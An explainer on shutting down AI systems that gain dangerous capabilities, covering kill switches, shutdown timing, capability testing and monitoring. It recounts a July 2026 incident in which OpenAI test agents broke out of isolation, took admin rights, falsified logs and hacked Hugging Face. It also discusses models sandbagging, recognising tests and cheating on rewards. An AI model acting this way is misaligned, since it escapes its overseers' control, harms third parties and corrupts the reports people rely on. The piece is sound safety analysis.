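# Shutting down AI systems that gain dangerous capabilities

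## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that has gained a dangerous capability?

Shutting down an AI system means ending all of its running copies and making sure nobody restarts them without a new decision. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, check those models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or running AI research without people. One common plan for keeping advanced AI safe is to watch for these abilities and stop or contain any system that gains one.

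Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses these plants to introduce the "kill switches" that American lawmakers have proposed for AI. The comparison is limited because a factory can have one big switch, whereas Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, calls the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" in Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*

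### What there is to switch off

A trained model is a set of files that store its weights, a very large collection of numbers. The weights do nothing on their own. To get an answer, someone loads them into the memory of specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and a program runs the user's text through them, a process called inference. A developer can load the same weights many times, and each loaded set is a running copy. Stopping one copy leaves the others and the files untouched, and a copy already in memory keeps running even if someone deletes the files.

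An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and it has more parts than the model alone. An ordinary program passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back in. The agent also needs passwords and access keys to get into other computers. If operators end the surrounding program, the agent stops acting, but the same weights go on serving other people. If they revoke its passwords and keys, the agent may keep running but can no longer get into those computers. Neither step stops what the agent has already started. For example, a script it installed on another machine will run without it.

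Commercial products already work at this level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. At lower levels, someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, or block one network address or many. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the developer may not control a given switch, and that broad stops do more collateral damage. Narrow stops require someone to know fairly precisely where the problem is.

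### From slowing down to deleting

Most responses to a dangerous system fall short of shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the measures available to a developer that controls access to its model, and much of the later discussion draws on that list. It does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can do little to enforce restrictions on those.

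| Measure | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The system handles fewer requests per hour or gets less computing power | All its abilities, at a slower rate |
| Restricting access | The developer blocks certain users, or removes tools such as web browsing | The model, for all other users and uses |
| Returning to an earlier model | Users get an older version | The newer weights, in storage |
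| Pause | Training, testing or use stops for a time | The weights and the intention to resume |
| Containment | The system loses networks, accounts or computers | Possibly a system that is still running |
| Shutdown | All running copies end, and a restart takes a new decision | The weights |
| Deletion of weights | The developer destroys the stored model | Any copy that someone else holds |

Public debate often treats these as the same thing. Taking a model off the market, for instance, is not yet a shutdown, because the developer's own staff can still use it, and problems can start inside the company. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored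 limited access. This was a pause in the strict sense because the company intended to resume access.

The measures further down the table are more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early chatbots that were withdrawn quickly, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days, but hardly anything depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once other firms have built it into their products, and in some industries an abrupt stop could itself kill people. Graded measures are meant to address these problems, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) takes the same approach. The bill, which was still in committee in mid-September, would have regulators consider a graded set of responses: throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

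Deleting a model's weights is less thorough than it seems if the developer keeps the data and code and can train the model again. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), an article for the Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic's safety policy at the end of 2024 provided for halting training or even deleting weights if the company could not meet its own standards. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would instead require the company to preserve the weights after an emergency order. Investigators need them to find out what happened, but as long as the weights exist, somebody could restart or steal the model.

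### Three meanings of "seeking new capabilities"

People who worry about AI systems seeking new capabilities may be thinking of any of three events: people make a model more capable, a running agent obtains resources that its operators did not give it, or a system helps build a more capable successor. A shutdown has to stop something different in each case.

When people make a model more capable, they usually do it through training. The resulting model can do something that its predecessor could not, perhaps something that nobody aimed at. Stopping it would mean ending the training run and any use of the intermediate versions that the developer saved. The model did not seek the new capability and may not have misbehaved, so the grounds for stopping will probably be a test result.

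People can also make a model more capable after its release, without changing the weights, by finding better tools or methods for using it. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit. Throttling is the mildest measure in the table, and it works in this story because the campaign needed more prompts than the old limit allowed.

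A running agent may obtain access, tools or computing power that its operators did not give it. Its weights stay the same, but a model that writes good code is more dangerous once it has an administrator's password. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a small early case in which The AI Scientist, a research system from the Tokyo company Sakana, tried to rewrite its own experiment code to get more time. Theorists expect this behaviour partly because more resources help with almost any task. Stopping such an agent means ending its processes, cancelling every key it holds, including those its operators did not issue, and finding any further copies it started. To confirm that it has stopped, somebody must first work out what it obtained.

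Another dangerous capability is helping to build a more capable successor. Hastings-Woodhouse treats this separately from gathering resources, because each improved system could speed up work on the next, and the process might become too fast for humans to intervene. Shutting down the system that is helping does little, because the successor's code, data and partly trained weights remain, and staff can continue with another model. The research project itself would have to stop. The system may also never disobey and so raise no alarm, since AI companies want their systems to help with research and may have approved every step. It is hard to say when to stop this work unless someone has set a limit in advance.

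### Five conditions

For a shutdown to work, someone must detect the capability, someone must decide to stop the system, the operators must be able to carry out the order, the system must not prevent them, and it must stay off.

Detection can fail because the tests have gaps or because there is more data than anyone reads. O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it was no longer being watched.

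Shutting down a system takes someone with the authority to do it and the nerve to use that authority. Nitzberg told Hall that people might have to act before they had all the information. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought that even where a kill switch was trivial to build, people would have incentives not to use it, because stopping a system disrupts operations and helps competitors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI companies, proposes rules for a supervisor with the power to stop a system. The rules would set what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. The supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act as well, on the ground that banking supervisors have failed most often by not using the powers they had.

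Whether operators can carry out a shutdown order depends on where the system runs. Vermeer described a local cutoff as a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one as almost impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as fairly straightforward for a system that runs only in data centres, but says that if the system is at large, somebody must first trace the hardware it runs on. A developer can also lose the ability to shut a system down by letting so much depend on it that nobody can safely withdraw it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore requires that no such dependency exist at any point during operation. If a dependency has already caused losses, the paper's fallbacks are to terminate the infrastructure, isolate the network or revoke credentials.

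The system might interfere with its own shutdown, for instance by disabling the mechanism or copying itself elsewhere. Many theorists expect capable agents to have reasons to do so, because an agent that is off cannot finish its task.

Shutting down a system also means keeping it off, which is easy to overlook. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates containment, which a system may survive as long as it cannot act freely, from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment first restores the earlier danger. A contained system that works against its operators might have left dormant copies on other devices. A more mundane and probably more common risk is that a team under deadline turns the model back on. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues list a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

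The plan works only if all five conditions hold. If, for illustration, each held 90 percent of the time and they were independent, the plan would work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Real failures would not be independent, because a system capable enough to hide an ability from its testers is also more likely to evade a shutdown. Failures would therefore tend to cluster in the most capable systems, where the plan matters most.

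### The time condition

A stop that meets all five conditions can still come too late. Counting from the moment when the system gains the capability, the plan needs

**detection delay + decision time + execution time < time to irreversible harm.**

In a hypothetical case, an agent obtains an administrator's password and needs 20 hours to copy its own weights to computers outside the company, after which the developer can no longer reach every copy. Monitoring detects the breach after 6 hours, managers take 3 more hours to decide to shut the agent down, and engineers take 1 hour to end its processes. The shutdown succeeds because these steps take 10 hours in total, which leaves 10 hours to spare.

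If the monitoring misses it until hour 18, the total is 22 hours and the stop fails. Even a perfect switch would be too late, because detection and decision alone take 21 hours. An automatic trip, which is a device or program that stops a process when a measured condition is met, would succeed because it needs no human decision and so cuts the total to 19 hours. But if a faster agent needed only 2 hours for the copying, the 3-hour meeting alone would be too long, however good the monitoring and the switch.

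Milder measures can increase the other side of the inequality, the time the agent needs to finish copying. Suppose that in the original case the engineers cut the agent's outgoing traffic to a quarter at hour 6, when the alarm comes. The remaining 14 hours of copying now take 56, which gives the managers time to deliberate.

Nobody knows the time to harm beforehand, and harm may build up gradually without a point of no return. Planners have more control over the left-hand side. OpenAI, which had to stop its own models in a July 2026 security incident, has since told responders to pause a flagged agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as Axios reported. This rule limits the decision time and makes stopping the default. Nitzberg's suggestion to Hall goes further, because each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a keep-alive message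 from the authorities every minute.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that letting a system run when it acts faster than any person can respond is already a decision to give away control, and that the people responsible should make that decision beforehand, with two parties agreeing, or not at all. That seems right, though it applies less strongly where engineers can specify the dangerous condition in advance and build an automatic cutoff for it. Gruetzemacher recommends such circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, but prefers a planned series of escalating measures against a system that adapts to the response.

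### Turing and Wiener

The off switch and doubt about its timing are both old ideas. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He argued that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if this worked, and he did not present it as a solution. In another talk from about the same year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

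The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that people may fail to shut down a fast machine in time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes checkers programs that could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued more generally that if a machine handles incoming data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. A working switch doesn't help an operator who similarly lacks the information needed to use it in time.

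Wiener's other example does not depend on a fast or clever machine. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

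## What happened when OpenAI had to stop its own models in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission as early as May. OpenAI stopped the test by July 20, and on July 29 it shut down one more version of the main model that was still running.

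Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report, which includes a dated list of events. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents at work. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response, so the description of its decisions below relies mainly on OpenAI's own account.

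OpenAI uses the ExploitGym test to find out whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws on its own. It turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests to see the model's full ability, and relies on isolation from the internet to keep the test safe. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model. The other model, which powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

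In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but expected an automated check of their methods. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about that check, but OpenAI was not running one. Neither account gives avoiding shutdown as a motive. The delays occurred because people noticed late or decided to carry on.

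### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began when agents in training needed files they could not reach. On May 12, one of them requested a missing file by leaving a note in a shared internal service that OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents were also using it to reach the internet, which their settings did not allow. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found several cases of forbidden internet access.

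OpenAI reports no decision in response. Interrupting a training run wastes expensive computing time, and the team may not have known how far the agents had gone. (On May 26 some of them used other people's exposed passwords to create pages on Hugging Face, which OpenAI considers a separate matter.) But OpenAI could have taken away the shared password the agents used to write to the service, as it did in early July, at much less expense.

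Leaving the channel open may also have changed the model, because the research prototype was trained while both the message board and internet access were available. In one of its training runs, agents sometimes earned rewards after exploiting their environment, and OpenAI later found that such probing became more common as the run went on.

On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

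Stopping would have been easiest on this date. The responders knew which test was responsible, and their advice counted. A stop would have lost them one test run, which the company could have repeated. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so agents probing a network could look like a sign that the test was working. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator rights over the shared service the day before. The agents kept those rights for more than a week.

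### The pause that did not help

This phase ended when the agents' traffic crashed the shared service late on July 4. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known flaws blocked. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI also paused some tests.

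When OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, it knew that agents had seized control of a piece of its infrastructure. Responders had identified the message board ten days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or about what the communication between agents meant. In early July OpenAI treated the problem as a security flaw in a piece of software and fixed the software. It has since acknowledged that behaviour of this kind does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

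OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so there was a safety argument for resuming them as well as a commercial one. But the repair did not last. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started running at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, about three hours later, agents in the tests were on the internet again.

This makes it doubtful that a stop on June 27 would have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI did stop some tests for about two days, and the problem returned within hours of the restart. A similar pause earlier would probably have ended the same way. To help, it would have had to last until somebody understood why the agents kept looking for a way out, which would have meant examining the model as well as the software.

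### Hugging Face ends the break-in

After the restart, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early on Saturday, July 11, they began extracting confidential data from the company's production servers. Over the next two days, they ran their own code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

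Nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company monitored the written reasoning of some of its models, but mainly when its staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. The agents did not alert anyone either. According to the newsletter Platformer, the METR investigation found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they do not know which, and nothing indicates that anyone at OpenAI was responding to the attack. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents got into Hugging Face's private network that evening and copied source code in the first hours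 of July 13. They still had the passwords and methods that others had posted on the board, so the loss of most of the group, including its leaders, did not end the attack.

Hugging Face did that later on July 13, when it locked the remaining agents out. It also contacted a cloud provider to cut them off from a rented machine they had taken over. Its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, had flagged the break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had removed the intruder and revoked the stolen credentials, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack. Its analysts had first tried to study the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

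OpenAI learned what had happened a week after Hugging Face acted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 17, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face had contained the agents, in the sense used in the first section, but had not shut them down. It could block access to its own systems, but no outsider could end the tests, which were running on OpenAI's computers. The tests continued for another six days, and by July 19 agents had broken into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

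### Stopping the test, then the model

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected to the shared service, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The agents did more damage during those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 16:00 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. An organisation needs some time to investigate an alert and act on it, but most of the damage to OpenAI's own systems that day came after the alarm.

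All of OpenAI's alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, fell on weekends, as did much of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents keep working on weekends, when the authority to stop them may rest with whoever is on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

By July 20 OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test. Responders also had to clean up what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories that served as message boards. Shutting down every copy of the first model would not have removed the danger, because other agents could still use what was left. On July 19 agents powered by a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had found key material from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves administrators.

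On July 20, responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, but it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered its own role. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

So far OpenAI had stopped a test, but the model behind most of the attack was still in use elsewhere in the company. By July 23 staff reported that all work involving the model's family had ended and that they had locked down the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it, which suggests that some related work had continued after the July 23 report. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training), which had been handling a small amount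 of traffic.

It therefore took OpenAI nine days after the test was stopped to get to the last version it has reported, even though it was searching its own systems and had good reason to hurry. A big developer may keep many versions of a model for different experiments, and it has to keep track of where they all are. The lockdown also limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

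### How much sooner could OpenAI have stopped?

The delay depends on where one starts counting and on what counts as stopping. The dates give these intervals:

| Counting from | Until the test stopped (July 20) | Until the last reported version stopped (July 29) |
|---|---|---|
| First observation by staff, about May 26 | 55 days | 64 days |
| Alert and advice to continue, June 27 | 23 days | 32 days |
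| Restart of the tests, July 7 | 13 days | 22 days |
| Start of the breach, July 11 | 9 days | 18 days |
| Alert that led to the stop, July 19 | 1 day | 10 days |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is true but mild, because staff did investigate the June alert and let the run continue, and on July 7 it was clear without hindsight that agents had taken over an internal service. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator whose subcommittee is examining the company's response, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test, in a September 9 letter quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The word fits the restart better than the events of May, when only one team knew part of what was happening.

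Stopping late proved far more disruptive than stopping early. OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and withdraw a whole family of research models. At the end of August it was still holding back some model work, including the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. The German broadcaster DW reported that two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the week of the disclosure.

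The on-call staff couldn't see any of this in June. They had to weigh the certain loss of a test run against a harm that probably seemed remote. If most such alerts come to nothing, the advice to carry on will almost always look right.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its new monitoring, in which automated systems read the agents' reasoning and actions and page staff about anything serious. The company says this system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Even if responders had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, as they did on July 19, they would have had more than 18 hours to spare.

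The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and breaking into other systems. But it concerns a case OpenAI had already studied in detail, and the next incident may look different. Accounts also differ somewhat on how reliable the records were. OpenAI states that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to falsify the record of their actions affected the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These were small trials, and the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it might well have caught them. Agents that had also learned to hide their reasoning would be much harder to catch.

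An earlier alert would also have needed someone to act on it, and in June no one did. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should help, because it makes pausing the default for staff. It will help less if staff treat an alarm as false once they can explain it. The responders on June 27 correctly explained what they were seeing, but they were wrong to treat that explanation as a reason to continue.

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have prevented much of the behaviour. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with a product's instructions and surrounding software. These safeguards help customers, but they help less in tests meant to measure what a model can do without restraints, and companies will presumably keep running such tests on their most capable and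 least understood models.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI's case, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's models had done the same.

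All of these disclosures came after OpenAI's, with Anthropic's first coming nine days later. OpenAI's admission may have prompted the other companies to search the records of their own past tests, and some may have already known and waited to speak. The disclosure dates show only the latest each company could have found out, so they cannot show whether any of them was quicker than OpenAI.

Anthropic's incidents also began differently. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Because these models had no barrier to break through, a monitor that watches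 for escapes could have missed the incidents.

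## How would a developer know that a system has gained a dangerous capability?

Developers can find out either by testing a model for dangerous abilities, usually before many people use it, or by monitoring its agents at work for signs that they are gaining access or resources. Testing may show that a model is able to steal an administrator's password, but developers need monitoring to detect a theft when it happens.

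### How a capability test works

Developers test for dangerous capabilities by running capability evaluations. Each evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen. In one common threat model, a person with little training uses an AI model's advice to make a known biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them, mostly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, when it gives meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat.

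Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, since they would have to let novices try. Instead, they score the model on safer tasks that someone building a weapon would need to master. Some tests consist of questions about laboratory work. Others are practical, like the hacking test ExploitGym. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with the model's help, and evaluators compare their results with those of novices who worked without it.

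A model's first test score often understates its ability. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will fail a hacking test by refusing, and a user may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They use a version that rarely refuses, connect it to tools such as a command line, try different prompts and sometimes train it further on the task. Seven of the twelve companies commit to doing this. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and prompts afterward.

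Companies test their models during training, before release and sometimes afterwards. Several run a quick screening test first and a full evaluation only if the screening cannot rule out a problem. Microsoft screens its models at least every six months. Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025, since replaced, required a full evaluation once a model reached four times the effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model evaluated. It also required one once six months of improvements in prompting and further training had accumulated.

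Comparing the score with the threshold takes judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the automation of AI research. One of its tests, CoBench, gives a model research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often it finds the cause. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased internal model scored 62.8 percent, while Anthropic would expect 85 percent from a model able to replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, below the 54.8 percent of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

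Anthropic's actual threshold, though, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, and no benchmark score translates directly into that. The company concluded that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models score too high for the tests to register further gains. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

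### Why a test can come too late

A model can gain a dangerous ability between two tests, so a developer has to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 80 points on some test, and a model might gain 15 points before the next one, then any score above 65 has to count as a warning. But nobody knows in advance how many points a model will gain, and some abilities improve suddenly.

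Developers also have little time to test. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, because a day is too short to test long tasks. thezvi points out that much of the evidence in such a review may also come from earlier versions of the model.

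A test can miss a dangerous capability if it ends too soon. OpenAI reports that the long-running model it paused earlier this year once spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and posted its results on a public website, whereas earlier models had given up. Testers who stopped after thirty minutes would have recorded that this model could not get out either.

### Models that recognise a test

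Tests are informative only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave six models prompts from evaluations and prompts typical of real use. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to sort the prompts using only the numbers inside each model as it read them. In all six models, the best probe reached an AUROC above 0.7. This means that, given a random prompt of each kind, the probe would rate the evaluation prompt as more likely to be from an evaluation over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

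So the models hold some information about whether they are in a test, but this doesn't show that they act on it. An Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes comes closer to showing that. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase rewards and gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that it was expected to show restraint. Before this training, presenting the tasks that way made little difference to how much the model cheated.

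Models' ability to recognise tests already affects real assessments. One outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The Decoder reported a similar doubt about OpenAI and Apollo Research's joint study of deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses test recognition as an issue for the company's fixed tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that measures how easily models can recognise a given test, so developers can find out which of their tests look most artificial.

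Most of this concerns tests of how a model chooses to behave. Recognizing a test distorts the results less when the test measures ability, because a model that knows it is taking a chemistry test still cannot answer questions beyond its knowledge. Recognition becomes a serious problem if the model also has a reason to do badly.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is hard to study because a model that hides an ability looks much like one that lacks it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies the problem through a contest between two teams. A red team trains five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and the others as decoys that perform fully but are meant to confuse the investigators. A blue team then has to work out which models are sandbagging.

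In a related exercise published by Anthropic, researchers instructed versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to behave oddly in different ways, and an automated auditor found the problem in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a passive form of sandbagging on research, which is unsurprising because such behavior could look like ordinary weakness. Ten cases are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

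Developers could also borrow a test that clinical psychologists use to detect patients faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four possible answers each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so a person with that score probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The method failed because the models favoured certain positions in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct ones. Larger models might behave differently, but a score in the normal range doesn't prove that a model tried its best.

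Evaluators can also try to recover the hidden ability, for instance by adding random noise to the model or training it further on the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that even basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they tried to sandbag. The worry is that more capable models could evade monitoring, and that people could train a model to fail its safety tests.

### Watching agents at work

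Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss. Staff look for passwords that nobody issued, new administrator accounts, forbidden internet connections, unexplained use of computing power and attempts to alter logs. Several of these signs appeared at OpenAI in May and June 2026. Ordinary security software can detect some of them from network records. For the rest, developers use a second AI model to read what the agent wrote and did.

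People cannot read all the transcripts themselves. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts this year. Even if each were only a couple of thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), together they would be more than a million times as long as *War and Peace*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. The probes caught some cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

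OpenAI combines these methods. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses probes first, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before a person responds. Since the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI has also used a monitor that follows a task from start to finish, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve.

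Anthropic's main monitoring system reviews transcripts after the agent has run, which adds to the detection delay. Anthropic accepts this delay for harm it can reverse.

Bad behaviour in general is also very common. Goodfire tested three leading open models and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. A monitor that raised an alarm for every instance of cheating would go off almost constantly, so it has to distinguish the few dangerous sessions from the many that involve only lesser misbehaviour.

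### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or about 1 in 112.

The same monitor would be right in about 99 percent of its alerts on a benchmark in which half the sessions were dangerous. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a benchmark score that depends on the share of alerts that are correct is a poor guide to how a monitor will do in practice.

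Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts related to real attacks, a share roughly ninety times smaller than in the example.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the 10,089 alerts will take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Because 99 percent of them are false, responders learn to expect false alarms and may assume that a real one is false too.

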